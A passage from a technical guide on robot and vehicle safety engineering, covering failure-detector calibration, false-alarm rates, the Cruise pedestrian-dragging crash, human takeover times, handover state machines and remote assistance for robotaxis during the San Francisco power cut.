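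3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th lowest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a later pick scores higher.

In general, with M successful runs and a target rate δ, the threshold is the score in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the next good pick is made under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the others. It causes a false alarm only if it falls in the top five, which has a 5% chance. This holds for any distribution of the scores.

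With M runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(M + 1). Römer and colleagues used ten successful runs for each real task, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was about 9%, but nine of the ten target rates they averaged over were lower.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only good runs, so a detector that never raises an alarm would meet it. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a cell calibrated on one set of 99 picks could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 7%. The proof also requires separate data for training the score and setting the threshold, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both.

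The guarantee fails when conditions change, which is its most serious limitation. About 70% of FIPER's test runs took place under altered conditions. This helps explain why the thresholds set to meet the guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of good runs, above the targets of 1% to 10%.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and changed starting positions. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. With a controller called π0, SAFE averaged 0.41 across nine alarm settings. Predicting failure on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. SAFE's best setting may have scored higher than its average.

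Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the score for always predicting failure. With another controller, π0-FAST, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, while always predicting failure scored 0.77. The method prepares a detector only for the kinds of change that someone thought to include. In the bracket cell, engineers should recalibrate after any change to the brackets' coating, the camera, the lighting or the learned controller.

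### How many alarms are real

Suppose the bracket cell makes 2,000 picks a day and 1% of them are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty picks and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

- Faulty picks: 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, of which it catches 18.
- Good picks: 1,980, of which it flags 99.
- Share of alarms that are real: 18 / (18 + 99) = 15%.

The detector sounds accurate, yet about 85% of its alarms are false because good picks are so much more common than faulty ones. With FIPER's published rates, the share would be lower still:

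| Detector | Real faults caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: catches 90%, flags 5% | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| FIPER, simple threshold | 18 | 693 | 3% |
| FIPER, band | 14 | 317 | 4% |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 12 | 257 | 4% |

FIPER might do better in a factory where conditions change less than in Römer's tests, but probably not well enough to justify calling a worker for every alarm.

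If the cell runs 16 hours a day, the 117 alarms in the example come about every eight minutes. At one minute each, workers spend more than an hour and a half a day on false alarms. They soon learn that the next alarm is probably false and that clearing it without looking is the quickest way back to work. If they do this half the time, nine of the 18 detected faults get through, along with the two that the detector missed, and the effective detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. Designers also react to false alarms, as when Uber made its test car wait a second before braking.

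Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make about half the alarms real, if the detector still caught 90% of faults. A stricter threshold usually catches fewer faults, so an automatic second check may work better. After an alarm, the cell could measure how far the gripper's fingers have closed and compare this with the width of a bracket. If the check confirms 90% of real faults and dismisses 90% of false alarms, about 16 real and 10 false alarms a day reach the worker, so 62% are real. However, the check would also increase missed faults from two a day to about four.

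This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A finger measurement doesn't depend on the camera, but a second neural network using the same image might well make the same mistake as the first.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) commissioned two reports and filed them with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

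| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; braking now would just avoid her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
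| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The collision software worked out the point of impact from where it had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. Exponent's analysis for Cruise identified this error as the root cause of the second movement. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and remain stationary after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost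 lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to place it in a different one.

Better pedestrian recognition would not have changed this response, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Its error was in estimating her location. Exponent also found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, so there was nothing for self-tests and watchdog timers to detect.

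| Diagnosis | Programmed response | Effect with a person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Side impact | Pull over out of traffic | Drags the person |
| Frontal impact | Emergency stop | Leaves the person where they are |
| Serious loss of driving ability | Slow gradually to a stop | Ends the dragging, but only after further movement |

Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape because it clears the lane for other traffic. The car finally stopped because of a check meant for a different problem. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and the software treated the resulting mismatch between the wheels as a loss of driving ability. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

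The car had enough information to treat its diagnosis as uncertain. It had been tracking a pedestrian just ahead, lost track of her, and then hit something. A side camera showed her legs throughout. A simple rule could have assumed that a person who disappears near the car just before a collision may be underneath it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. It was designed to wait only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have intervened. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

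Cruise was also slow to use what its staff knew. One remote worker later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing bumps, but Quinn Emanuel found that news of the dragging first spread across the company when an engineer posted it at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise did not interview the remote staff until 10 October. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit, accusing Cruise of not disclosing the second movement. Cruise says it has updated the software, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*.

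### A rule for choosing the response

For each kind of alarm, the designer needs to estimate severity, time left and confidence. Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow, including harm from the response itself. Time left is how long it will be before that harm occurs, compared with how long each response takes. Confidence is how reliably the system can identify the cause, which matters most when another plausible cause would make the response dangerous.

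The machine should use the first of these rules that applies:

1. **It may have touched or trapped someone.** Stop, and do not move again without a person's approval. The only exception is a movement that is safe under every plausible diagnosis, such as the short lift at the tray.
2. **Someone could be hurt before a person has time to respond.** Go to the safe state for that phase automatically, without waiting for a diagnosis.
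3. **The cause is clear, and another attempt would be harmless even if the diagnosis were wrong.** Retry, within a fixed limit.
4. **Performance is getting worse, and a lower speed would reduce the danger.** Slow down and tell the worker why.
5. **Anything else.** Stop in the safe state and call a person, showing the possible causes and not just the likeliest.

A short calculation shows how much confidence a risky movement requires. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm from moving if they are, and h the harm from staying put if they are not. Moving is better only if:

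p × H < (1 − p) × h

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if p is below about 0.1%. An estimate that low would be unjustified after the car hit something where a pedestrian had just been, and none of the failure detectors described above is accurate enough to support one.

For the bracket cell, the rules give these responses:

| Event | Severity | Time left | Confidence in the cause | Response |
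|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes completely on empty air | Very low | Plenty | High, because the finger position confirms it | Retry |
| The gripper misses three brackets and the image is blurred | Low | Minutes | Moderate: dirty lens or a new coating | Slow down and call someone |
| The failure detector raises an alarm over the bin | Low | Seconds | Low | Pause and check the finger position; call the worker if it doesn't match a bracket |
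| Two sensors on one joint disagree | High | Less than a second | Low, but the response is the same whichever is wrong | Stop and cut the power |
| The arm meets unexpected force at the tray | High | Less than a second | Low: a jammed bracket or a trapped hand | Stop, lift 2 cm if the pressure continues, then hold and call someone |

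## Handing control between the robot and a person on the spot

When the robot cannot resolve an alarm by itself, it stops and calls a person. That person has to take control of a machine that may be holding a load or pressing on something, often without having seen what went wrong. The danger is greatest when both try to move the arm, or when the robot has released control but the person thinks it is still in control.

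### The steps of a handover

A handover from the robot to the worker in the bracket cell has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A bracket jams under the gripper, and the robot's permitted retries do not free it.
2. **Request.** A lamp and a sound call the worker, and a display lists the possible causes. The robot keeps control.
3. **Readiness check.** The system checks that someone has picked up the pendant, selected manual mode and gripped its enabling switch, which permits motion only while a person holds it.
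4. **Transfer.** The safety controller stops accepting motion commands from the robot's program and accepts them only from the pendant.
5. **Confirmation.** The pendant shows that the worker has control. The worker makes a small test movement and sees the arm follow.

A designer can check the sequence by writing it as a list of states and naming the one party that has control in each:

| State | Who has control | What the arm does | What ends the state |
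|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Robot | Picks brackets | A trigger |
| Stopping | Robot | Slows to a standstill | The arm is at rest |
| Waiting | Robot | Holds still while the lamp is on | The readiness check succeeds, or two minutes pass |
| Unanswered | Robot | Stays put with its brakes on and motors off while the system calls the supervisor | Someone arrives and passes the readiness check |
| Manual | Worker | Moves only on the worker's command, at up to 250 mm/s | The worker lets go of the enabling switch |
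| Paused | Worker | Holds still | The worker grips the switch again, or asks to hand back |
| Handing back | Worker | Holds still while the robot checks that it can continue | The worker gives the start command, or the check fails and the arm stays paused |

The transfer has no row in the table because it should be instantaneous. If the switch between the two command sources fails partway, the safety controller accepts commands from neither and the arm stays stopped. The emergency stop works in every state, and the light curtain works in all but manual and paused, where the worker may need to put a hand beside the gripper. In those states, the enabling switch and the speed limit protect the worker instead.

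Autoware's *Fail-safe*, part of the documentation for an open-source self-driving system, describes a similar list for a car that has to stop itself. A single gate selects either the normal driving commands or those of the emergency manoeuvre. The manoeuvre can be inactive, operating, succeeded or failed, and a designer can easily forget the failed state. If a comfortable stop fails, the car can switch to an emergency stop, but it can't switch back. Autoware has not yet released its function for asking a driver to take over. Developing the fallback first is sensible, because it has to work when nobody responds to the request.

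### When the stop has to come first

A person can prevent harm by taking over only if:

detection time + takeover time < time until harm

If the person would not have enough time to take over before harm occurs, the machine must first reach a state in which it can wait. To work out how much time the person has, the designer should take the time until harm and subtract the time the person's first action needs to take effect. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to act on it.

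A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 361 m in ten seconds. If its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 m ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, which is too soon for a ten-second handover. The car can stop in about 109 m by braking at 6 m/s², so it has to brake by itself without waiting for the driver. A motorway exit 2 km ahead leaves 55 seconds, which is enough time for a handover.

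Even at a slow 250 mm/s, an arm moves 0.68 m in 2.7 seconds, roughly the average takeover time in driving studies. That is far enough to reach a hand at the tray. A worker who has to put down a seal and find the pendant would probably need longer than a driver. If the safety controller stops the arm instead, taking 0.06 seconds to command the stop and braking at 3.3 m/s², the arm moves only about 2.4 cm.

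The designer also has to allow for a person who never answers. The machine then needs enough time to wait, give up and stop:

detection time + waiting time + stopping time < time until harm

If the car waits ten seconds and then brakes gently at 4 m/s², it needs another 9 seconds and 163 m to stop, for a total of about 19 seconds and 524 m. This is usually the stricter requirement, because the wait has to be long enough for slow drivers.

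If the machine cannot meet both conditions, it has to reach a safe state before it hands over control. A bench-mounted arm should do so every time, because stopping costs a few seconds of production. Other machines can't always stop where they are:

| Machine | How long it can wait | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-mounted arm | Indefinitely once stopped | Stop, then ask |
| Walking humanoid | Standing, until its battery runs down | Put the foot down, sit if possible, then ask |
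| Car at 130 km/h | While the road ahead suits the system | Keep driving and ask; stop if nobody answers |
| Aircraft | While it has fuel | Keep flying and ask; land if nobody answers |

The humanoid should never hand over control of its balance. A person can tell it where to go, but a lean doubles every 0.2 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to correct by hand.

### How long people take

The best evidence on takeover time comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

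Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes the time:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Driver taking over for the second time, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Request given by sound, not only by a visual signal | −1.41 s |
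| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 m in the extra 1.33 seconds that a driver holding a phone needs.

People also take longer to take over when they are given more time. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on willingness as well as ability, and a designer cannot apply a time measured under one limit to another.

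The spread between people matters more to a designer than the average. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues give measures how the averages varied between conditions, not how drivers varied within one. Two experiments they mention do show how drivers differed. When drivers had to brake at a red stop sign, the average was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.24 seconds, or 28% of the average. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, or 47% of the average.

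Suppose a group of drivers averages 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, or about 40%. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, the results are:

| Drivers who have not yet taken over | Time since the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 s | 172 m |
| 1% | 6.2 s | 225 m |
| 0.1% | 8.4 s | 303 m |

A system that allowed only the average takeover time would give a large share of drivers too little time to take over. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes the same point by describing collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

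Real drivers may well be slower than this. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people in a simulator know something will probably happen. Being able to anticipate the request cut the average by about half a second. The curve also leaves out anyone who has fallen asleep and doesn't respond.

### How well people control the machine at first

A driver who touches the brake two seconds after a takeover request may not yet understand the road situation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Haste might cause the poor control, or difficult situations might cause both the fast takeovers and the poor control. Either way, designers should not treat a fast response as proof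 that the driver has taken over well.

The two reviews reached opposite findings on urgency and traffic. Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, whereas the review of 51 studies linked urgent requests to times that were 37% longer. Traffic slowed drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review but was associated with quicker takeovers in the other. The reviews may have defined urgency and traffic differently, but a designer can't count on a more alarming signal to produce a faster takeover.

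Drivers seem to take over better when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of eleven studies that linked longer time limits to slower but better takeovers. It concluded that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review they cite considered ten seconds adequate.

The worker in the bracket cell can take as much time as they need, because the arm is already at rest. The most likely mistake is then a first movement in the wrong direction, especially by someone whose skill has faded in the way Bainbridge described. After a transfer, the pendant could limit the first movement to 1 cm, so that the worker would find out which way the arm goes before it could bend a bracket or crush a finger.

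### The rules for cars

UN Regulation 157 has the most detailed handover rules for any machine in public use. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists later amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 and added rules for lane changes.

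The regulation deals with each step of the handover:

- **Readiness.** The car monitors whether the driver is in the seat, belted and available. It needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, from the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver and asks them to take over within 15 seconds.
- **Trigger.** For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
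- **Request.** The car keeps driving and switches off films or other entertainment on its own screens. After four seconds at most, the request has to become more insistent and include a warning the driver can feel, such as vibration.
- **Transfer.** The driver can override the system at any time, but a light accidental touch on the steering wheel should not count.
- **No answer.** The car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It normally slows at no more than 4 m/s² and turns on its hazard lights. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

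In the example above, only about one driver in 5,000 would need more than ten seconds, so the limit is reasonable for people who are awake. The rule for planned events amounts to the 524 m calculation. A car cannot meet that rule when its sensors first detect a lorry at 200 m, so the regulation separately requires it to brake or swerve by itself in an emergency.

A newer United Nations regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but leave the driver responsible throughout. The driver does not get ten seconds to take over and has to be ready at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot worked this way in the Key Largo crash. These systems do not fit the rule that exactly one party has control, because the car steers while the driver is responsible for where it goes.

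### How handovers fail

Mascherona and colleagues argue that high levels of automation in nuclear plants are acceptable only if the risk during handovers is. Their five levels differ in who controls the process:

| Level | Who controls the process |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The person |
| 2. Decision support | The person, with alarms and analysis from the machine |
| 3. Shared control | Both, with the person as the fallback |
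| 4. Supervisory control | The machine, under constant human supervision |
| 5. Autonomous | The machine |

They consider handovers a problem only at levels 3 and 4. The bracket cell doesn't fit this scheme well. Nobody supervises it constantly, as level 4 requires, yet it hands over control whenever a bracket jams. A designer therefore shouldn't assume from a label such as "autonomous" that there will be no handovers.

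Their list of unsafe actions is more useful because a designer can go through it line by line. The right-hand column applies it to the bracket cell.

| Action | How it can go wrong | Example in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Machine watches for reasons to hand over | It misses or misreads them, or stops watching before the takeover is complete | The robot stops checking the gripper's force once the lamp is on |
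| Machine asks the person to take over | It asks too late or not at all | The arm pulls at a wedged bracket until the bracket bends |
| Person asks for control | They ask too late, or when only the machine can control the process safely | The worker selects manual while the arm is moving fast |
| Person takes over | They don't, they do so without understanding the situation, or they leave the takeover incomplete | The worker picks up the pendant but leaves the cell in automatic |
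| Person hands control to the machine | They do so while the original problem remains | The bracket is still wedged |
| Machine takes over from the person | It does so too late, or fails to act when the person is incapacitated | The arm keeps moving after the worker faints |

Mascherona and colleagues trace the machine's part in these errors to wrong or missing sensor readings, hardware failures and gaps in training data. Human causes include too much or too little trust, poor training and distraction. A display can also hide or misrepresent what the person needs to know. The analysis doesn't report how often these failures occur, so it helps a designer find possible failures but not rank them.

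An incident at Arkansas Nuclear One on 25 April 2010, described in a draft notice from the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2010), shows how two competent people can leave a takeover incomplete. Technicians were about to calibrate instruments that showed the reactor at about 30% power when it was at about 20%. The procedure called for the operator to put the control rods in manual first, so that the automatic system (the ICS) would not respond to the changing readings.

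A technician told the operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual." But the rods were still in automatic, and nobody switched them to manual. When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the automatic system withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds. Indicated power climbed to almost 50%, and a separate protection system shut the reactor down before the operators could work out what was happening. All the rods went fully back in, according to the NRC's event notification.

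The technician said what they intended to do and the operator said what state the controls were in, so the conversation sounded complete even though nobody had moved the switch. The NRC's draft lists miscommunication, failure to follow the procedure, the lack of a briefing and weak supervision as causes. Better briefings would help, but it would be more reliable to have an interlock that blocked the calibration until the rod controls themselves signaled that they were in manual.

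The pendant in the bracket cell should likewise show the safety controller's actual mode, not the mode the worker requested. If the two differ, the arm should not move.

### Enabling switches, hand guiding and the single point of control

The enabling switch on a pendant has three positions, and the arm can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may do either. Holding the switch in the middle only allows motion, so the worker also has to press a direction key to move the arm.

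Workers sometimes tape down an enabling switch that is tiring to hold. The safety controller can defeat this by requiring the worker to release the switch fully after every stop before the arm can move again. If a technician has to stand within the arm's reach while the worker moves it, the technician needs a second enabling switch, and the arm should move only while both people hold their switches.

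For hand guiding, the arm usually has a handle with its own enabling switch. ISO/TS 15066 builds a stop into both ends of the process:

1. The arm moves to the handover position and goes into a monitored stop.
2. The person takes hold of the handle and grips the enabling switch, which releases the stop.
3. The person guides the arm.
4. The person lets go, and the monitored stop takes effect again.
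5. The person leaves the shared space, and the robot can resume automatic work.

Hand guiding gives more natural confirmation than a pendant, because the person feels the arm respond. It also puts the person closer to the arm, so the designer has to limit the arm's speed and check for places where it could trap the guiding hand against the bench.

The single point of control determines whose commands the arm follows. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists a new section of ISO 10218-2 that covers it along with local and remote control. These topics are related because a network connection lets someone start a robot without seeing who is beside it. For example, a production engineer might load a new program from an office while a worker has two fingers under the gripper.

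While the worker has the pendant in manual mode, the safety controller should reject start commands from the cell's main panel, the factory network and any remote staff. It should also reject attempts to change the mode or raise the speed limit. This rule applies only to commands that start or alter motion. Anyone must be able to stop the arm, whoever is in control.

If the worker puts the pendant down and goes to lunch, the arm should stay paused until the worker, or a supervisor who has checked the cell, deliberately hands control back. Control should not return to the robot after a time limit, because someone else may have reached in to look at the jam.

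### Handing control back to the robot

Handing control back to the robot may be harder than it looks. The person is already alert and knows what has happened, but the robot may have much less information. The worker may have moved the arm, taken a bracket out of the gripper or pushed the bin aside, and some of these changes will not show up in the robot's records.

The arm can move violently if the program takes back control with a target that no longer matches the arm's position. Suppose the worker backs the arm off by 30 cm, but the program still contains the old target. If the program commands the arm to return there within its next 0.1-second cycle, the commanded speed is 3 m/s. At best, the safety controller detects this and stops the arm again. To prevent it, the robot should replace the stored target with the arm's measured position before the transfer and then plan a new path.

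The arm may now be in a position that never appeared in the learned controller's training recordings. An ordinary programmed motion can move it slowly to its usual starting point before the learned controller takes over. The robot should also take a new camera image and check whether the gripper is empty. If any of these checks fails, the robot should refuse to take control and show the worker why.

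The worker has to confirm that the original problem is gone and that nobody is within the arm's reach before it restarts. Putting the pendant back in its holder should not start the arm, since the worker might do that just to free both hands.

### When the person cannot act

A machine sometimes has to take control from a person who has fainted or fallen asleep. It can err by leaving an incapacitated person in control or by overriding someone who is coping well.

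Garmin's Autoland system can choose an airport, descend and land a small aircraft without a pilot. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start itself. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft and had only one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to Daleo (2026), *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

That activation took place on 20 December 2025, and neither pilot was incapacitated. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the account from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, flew the plane to an airport near Denver and landed it.

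The pilots could have switched the system off, but they left it on because they were flying in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned. The operator described it as all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not keep some of its help and do the rest themselves.

The landing is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, though it is a single case with two able pilots watching. Falling cabin pressure triggered the system, so the landing is not evidence that Autoland can recognise an unconscious pilot. That recognition is less important in this design, because the system responds to a measurable danger and lands the aircraft unless a conscious pilot takes back control.

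Autoland's radio message was less well designed. It announced "pilot incapacitation", which was false, and listeners repeated the claim on social media. Controllers might have cleared the runway anyway, but a false report about the pilots could also mislead rescuers. The system had measured cabin pressure, not the pilots' condition, so "automatic emergency landing, pilot condition unknown" would have been accurate.

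An arm on a bench can respond to an incapacitated worker much more simply. It stops if the worker faints while moving it and lets go of the enabling switch, or if their hand cramps and squeezes the switch too hard. The robot doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the worker or finish the job, but the cell should call for help if the switch opens during a movement and nobody touches the pendant for the next minute.

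## Handing control to remote staff who serve many machines

Unlike the worker in the bracket cell, who can see a jam and reach the arm, the people who help a driverless taxi work in a remote centre, where a few of them serve a whole fleet. This works well as long as the machines need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused hundreds of robotaxis to request help within a few hours, and the backlog left some of them stopped in junctions.

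### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a path, and the machine keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, the distant person steers, accelerates and brakes. The two need very different equipment:

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the motion | The machine | The remote person |
| What the person sends | An answer, an approval or a suggested path | Continuous steering and speed commands |
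| Delay it can tolerate | Seconds, if the machine can wait safely | A few tenths of a second, and less at higher speeds |
| Video | Clear enough to judge the scene | Live, continuous and wide enough to drive by |
| If the link fails | The machine carries on or parks | The machine has to brake by itself at once |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 4 m in that time at 30 mph and 1.3 m at 10 mph, and the driver's reaction time adds to the distance. No research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

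Markey's office sent questions to seven operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when a car is at or below 2 mph, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. If the link failed at 10 mph, a car that detected the failure after 0.3 seconds and braked at 3 m/s² would stop in just under 5 m. At 30 mph, it would need about 34 m.

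Waymo has a tool that falls between the two. If a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says in its letter that nobody has used the tool outside training.

Bad advice from remote staff can cause harm even when the machine controls its own motion. All the operators told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but if it asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it has much less to check the answer against. Designers should therefore treat a remote answer as a possible cause of harm, and log and review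 it like any other input.

### What operators have disclosed

The table combines the operators' letters with the figures that Markey's office obtained afterwards. Delays are one-way.

| Operator | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not disclosed |
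| Motional | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over without help |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. About half of the staff worked in the Philippines, but Waymo's specialists for collisions and other emergencies were all in the United States. Staff answered requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolved most requests on their own before anyone replied.

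All seven operators refused to say how often staff help their vehicles. Waymo's other figures allow only a loose upper limit on its rate. Its cars drove about four million miles a week, or an average of 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate could be a hundredth of that. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but this doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

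Markey's office emphasizes transmission delay and Waymo's overseas staff. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay from abroad would matter if staff drove the cars remotely. But when a stopped car requests guidance, the wait for an available staff member can be thousands of times longer, and none of the companies published its longest wait.

### Remote help for arms and humanoids

Markey's questions covered only road vehicles, but the same distinction applies to other robots. Suppose the camera in the bracket cell detects a grey object that might be a glove. A remote technician could look at the image and answer "not a bracket", and the arm would then leave the object in the bin. This is remote assistance, and a one-minute wait for the answer would only delay production.

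Remote control of an arm near a person is much riskier. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 12.5 cm after something goes wrong before a remote command could stop it, even if the operator reacts instantly. The on-site safety controller must therefore still be able to stop the arm, whoever is steering.

A humanoid's balancing software also has to run on board, because a small lean would grow almost sixfold during the same half-second round trip. A remote operator can still guide the robot's hands or choose its destination.

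### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

| Time | Event |
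|---|---|
| 12 PM | Cars start to meet dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| 3 PM | Waymo begins to bring some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its taxi service and works faster to park cars or return them to the depot |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

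Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

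Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the power cut, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have been made without one. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The failures still did serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

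Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff, because the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised two other possibilities, that the cars rejected the advice they received or that Waymo managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account suggests an overload. Although this account comes from the company itself, the timing fits, since the cars coped for about five hours and then stalled when requests surged. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

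Waymo's cars normally resolve most questions themselves while they wait for remote staff, so much of the queue clears without an answer. At dark traffic signals, the cars waited for an answer before they crossed. This made the overload worse, and each unanswered request kept a car in the road.

Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stopped in a line and staff answer the last car's request first, that car still can't move. By the time the road clears, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to send another request. Staff may need to release the front car first, which is hard in a system that treats every request as independent.

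### How a backlog forms

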